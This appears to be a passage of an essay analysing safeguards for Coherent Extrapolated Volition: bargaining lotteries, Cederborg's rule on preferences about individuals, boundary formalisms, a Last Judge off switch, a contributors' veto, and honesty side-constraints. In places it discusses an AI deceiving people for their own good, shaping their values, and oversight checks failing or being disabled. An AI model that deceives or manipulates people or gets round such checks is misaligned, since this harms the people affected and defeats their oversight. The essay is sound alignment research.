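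It doesn't help much if the fanatics are rarer. If they were one person in 10,000 and the AI could think of a punishment a hundred times worse, the expected value would still be about −999. According to Cederborg, the deal can be arbitrarily bad as long as the AI can imagine something far worse. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. A reader of his post suggests a group of five people, one of them a sadist, who have to decide about some cake and some spanking. The sadist has a 20 per cent chance of winning the imagined lottery. If his plan is worth −10 to each of the others and the cake is worth +1, the lottery's expected value for each of them is −1.2, so they would do better to let him hurt them a little.

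Removing the lottery would take away the fanatics' threat, but it would bring back the problem of the selfish 80 per cent, because any united majority, however narrow, could do what it liked to everybody else.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital agreeing that this is "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start the bargaining from a lottery, but he doesn't say what should replace it. His example uses milder figures, with 1 per cent of people wanting a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. The lottery's expected value to the others is then −0.01, so they would accept a future that is worth nothing to them, and the 1 per cent could take all of it. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV, though he doubts that unaided humans should try it anyway.

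The concession supports both sides of the 2004 exchange. A dangerous rule stayed in the 2016 article for about seven years, which supports Yudkowsky's view that thoughtful people get such rules wrong. But the mistake was leaving individuals without protection, which is what had worried Rovner.

### Preferences about Steve

Cederborg proposes a rule to prevent the bargain. A preference about Steve counts only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Steve stands for any individual, so the rule protects everyone equally. Under this rule the fanatics' wish to punish heretics doesn't count, so they have nothing to threaten anyone with. Fred's wish to kill his own Steve wouldn't count either, even if it survived fifty years of reflection.

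Cederborg thinks the lottery is only one result of a flaw in every AI that does what a group wants, whether through CEV or a simple majority vote. Such an AI adopts preferences about Steve that billions of other people choose. He concludes that after an acceptable repair, CEV would no longer be an AI that serves a group, and he considers his rule necessary but not sufficient. Yudkowsky could reply that this is Rovner's individual procedure again. It is milder than Rovner's version, though, because people would still decide together about everything that doesn't concern a particular person.

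How much that leaves depends on what "about Steve" means. People who want a dam may never have heard of Steve, though it will flood his house. A wish to create new minds and torture them isn't about any existing person, so the selfish majority could still pass its rule about computing power. Cederborg says the limit works on any common-sense reading of its terms. That is a fair claim about the fanatics' bargain, but the dam and the new minds would need another rule.

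The rule also does not protect a person's development, since it only governs whose preferences the AI adopts once it knows them. To isolate the problem with bargaining, Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, which sets aside everything that can go wrong in extrapolating someone. If a preacher in the model has convinced Steve that he deserves to suffer, Steve's delegate will faithfully report that he approves of the fanatics' preference, and the AI will count it.

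The condition about concern has another gap, which is that it doesn't require the other person's approval. The serene Fred who wanted to relieve his sister of her anger was concerned for her well-being as he understood it, so his wish would count even if she disapproved. The AI could also require her approval, but then it would have to ignore parents' hopes for a baby who can't yet approve of anything.

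The rule might not last. In the version that Cederborg analyses, the delegates vote only once, on which AI should come next. The rule keeps hostile preferences out of that vote, but people might choose a successor without the rule for an innocent reason, such as simplicity, and fanatics could then start bargaining again. To prevent this, a designer could treat a wish to drop the rule as a preference about every person it protects. Each person could then refuse to give up her own protection, whatever the others decided.

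### Boundaries around persons

In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg connects his argument with "Membrane formalisms". These are attempts to define mathematically where a person ends and the rest of the world begins, so that designers can forbid an AI to cross the line. One common tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If I is the state of the inside, O the state of the outside and B the state of the boundary, then

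P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

Someone who knows the state of the boundary gains no further information about the inside by learning about the outside. A person's boundary would include her senses, through which the world affects her, and her movements, through which she affects it.

An AI that respected this boundary could talk to the modelled woman but couldn't change her beliefs directly. That would rule out the dean's brainwashers, who rewrote Beth's values directly, but not the propagandist, because his true stories all reach the woman through ordinary communication. A strict boundary would also forbid much of CEV itself, such as inserting knowledge into people's minds. The AI could do this only if the person had agreed to it, so a boundary would have to be combined with something like the authorisation version.

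Groups such as families and towns also have boundaries that keep some things in and others out, and the closed community whose elders beat their beliefs into a girl has a stricter boundary than most. An AI that protected every boundary equally would leave her inside. The designers would have to give a person's boundary more weight than a community's, which seems right but doesn't follow from the equation. Protection for boundaries would also last no longer than other limits in the initial dynamic, unless the designers made it apply to whatever the AI builds as its replacement.

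### A judge with an off switch

A designer who doubts that any rule set in advance will work could have someone check the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky suggests a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who sees the prediction and answers with a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. In 2004 he wasn't sure whether a finished theory would need such a judge. Arbital suggests that the judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

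The arrangement is this drastic because a judge who could explain her objection would be telling the programmers what to change. Arbital illustrates the danger with ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result, and reject it because it has no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. Allowing the judge a single bit is a compromise between these two dangers, though even single bits add up over repeated attempts. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three starting points, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many should rethink the strategy.

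A judge would probably notice if the AI planned to torture people, but shaping is harder to see because the people it affects may be happy at the end. If the judge sees a world in which everyone is selfish and satisfied, she can't tell whether someone else caused the nice 20 per cent to change their minds. She would need to see the history, or the results of other runs with different influences. Harmless things may well upset her, too. Yudkowsky thinks that something about even a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, and that he would get at least one of ten hard cases wrong if he had to judge them.

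An extrapolated judge would understand more, but in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg argues that she might share the fault she is supposed to catch. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so they try to extrapolate Steve but extrapolate something slightly different. The resulting mind knows what has happened. Because it didn't come from a human, it feels uncomfortable about vetoing anything that humans have started, and it approves an AI that will hurt Steve. The real Steve doesn't object because he never spotted the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object because the mistaken definitions determine its goal.

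The designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced him. Cederborg objects with the example of Dave, a mind that approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if the result is Dave. The requirement strongly favours minds like this. Every faithful extrapolation of Steve might reject a procedure that favours Daves. The requirement would then exclude them all and could leave a Dave to speak for Steve. Although nobody set out to shape Dave, his approval is as poor as evidence as the serene Fred's gratitude, because the requirement selected Dave for approving, just as Fred's mentor produced the gratitude.

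Cederborg made up both cases to show what could happen, and he doesn't estimate how likely either is. He doesn't oppose having a judge, but he compares this off switch to a seat belt, which becomes dangerous if a driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. If the judge kept saying no, a sensible team might also decide that the switch was faulty and disable it, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse.

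The judge decides before the AI starts to act, so her verdict doesn't have to remain in force when the procedure replaces itself. But she can't intervene later. She could prevent the AI's third successor from shaping people only if the forecast she saw went that far and she recognised what it showed.

### The contributors' vote

Arbital proposes a vote by the contributors as a safeguard against a selfish majority. The contributors' combined volition, weighted by how much each person contributed, accepts or rejects the result of extrapolating everyone as a whole. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects the new result too, the AI shuts down. A person has weak grounds for complaining that the AI ignored her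 ruthless side, because that side would have excluded everyone else.

The second attempt would probably discard the selfish majority's wish to raise other people's children to be selfish. It would also discard the propagandist's own wishes if he cared nothing for his listeners. But his influence would remain, because the woman he taught to hate the next valley might care a good deal about other people in general, and her hatred could still count. Well-meaning shapers, including the mentor who made Fred serene, would keep their full influence.

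The contributors' vote also has the weakness of an extrapolated judge. If a persuasive AI inside the model can reach everyone, it can presumably reach the modelled contributors too. They would do better to vote on a record of how the result varied with different outside agents than on the result alone. The vote also gives the contributors a power that nobody else has, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's 2004 statement that the programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. This power is only a veto, but the AI has to delete modelled people's worries about the veto to keep it from influencing them. Like the judge, the contributors decide before the AI acts and have no say over later procedures.

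### A floor that volition cannot override

*Position* proposes a limit that would hold whatever people's extrapolated volitions turned out to be. It makes competence the AI's objective and treats accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as side-constraints in Nozick's sense, which the AI may not violate to get better results. A CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would welcome some kindly deception, but these constraints would rule this out.

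This matters for a person's development because an AI that cares about results has a motive to lie for people's own good. *Position* notes that inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients stick to it, and that overstatement can get someone through marathon training. The floor would stop an AI from curing Fred's hatred with an invented story about Steve. It would probably also stop the AI from misleading people with true stories, as the propagandist does.

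The floor would not stop the AI from choosing what the person learns. *Position* lets the system decide how to frame information, what to emphasize and when to present it, as an honest doctor does. An AI could therefore decide which side the woman torn between liberty and equality ended up on without telling her anything false. To prevent that, the floor would need a separate limit on shaping.

Whether such a limit belongs there depends on the answer to the objection that the floor is just a bundle of Western values. *Position* replies that each item has a standard outside anyone's preferences. Accuracy, for instance, is judged against reality, and honesty against what the system itself believes. The independence version of the ban comes closest to having such a standard, because the AI can measure how far the result depends on outside agents' goals, though someone would still have to decide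 how much dependence is too much. The authorisation version is further from having one, since people disagree about what counts as agreement.

A floor will outlast the procedure only if it also limits what the AI may build next. Yudkowsky would object that the programmers had then taken an irreversible step. *Position* suggests that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Applied to CEV, this would let living people decide whether to change the floor, so an agent who had persuaded everyone in the model still couldn't remove it. But it would also tie the AI to the judgement of people who lack the knowledge that the extrapolation was supposed to add.

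### Leaving the limit to the extrapolated people

Yudkowsky's own choice, which leaves the decision to the extrapolated people, avoids that difficulty. They would know more and have thought for longer, so they should be better at defining shaping. If they adopt a ban, they can make it bind every later procedure. Of all the possible limits, this one would last longest and depend least on the programmers.

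A ban on shaping adopted by the modelled population would do nothing during the first extrapolation, when these people are acquiring the values with which they decide. A preacher who had won over most of them might welcome a strict and permanent ban. His followers would sincerely support it, and it would protect his work from every later rival.

The programmers could reduce this danger with a temporary limit. It would cover the first extrapolation and then lapse unless the people it had protected chose to renew it. They would make that choice without a preacher's influence, and the programmers would not have bound anyone permanently. The limit would not protect the nice minority from a majority that was selfish without anybody's influence, because that majority could let it lapse and then vote to have the others' children grow up selfish.
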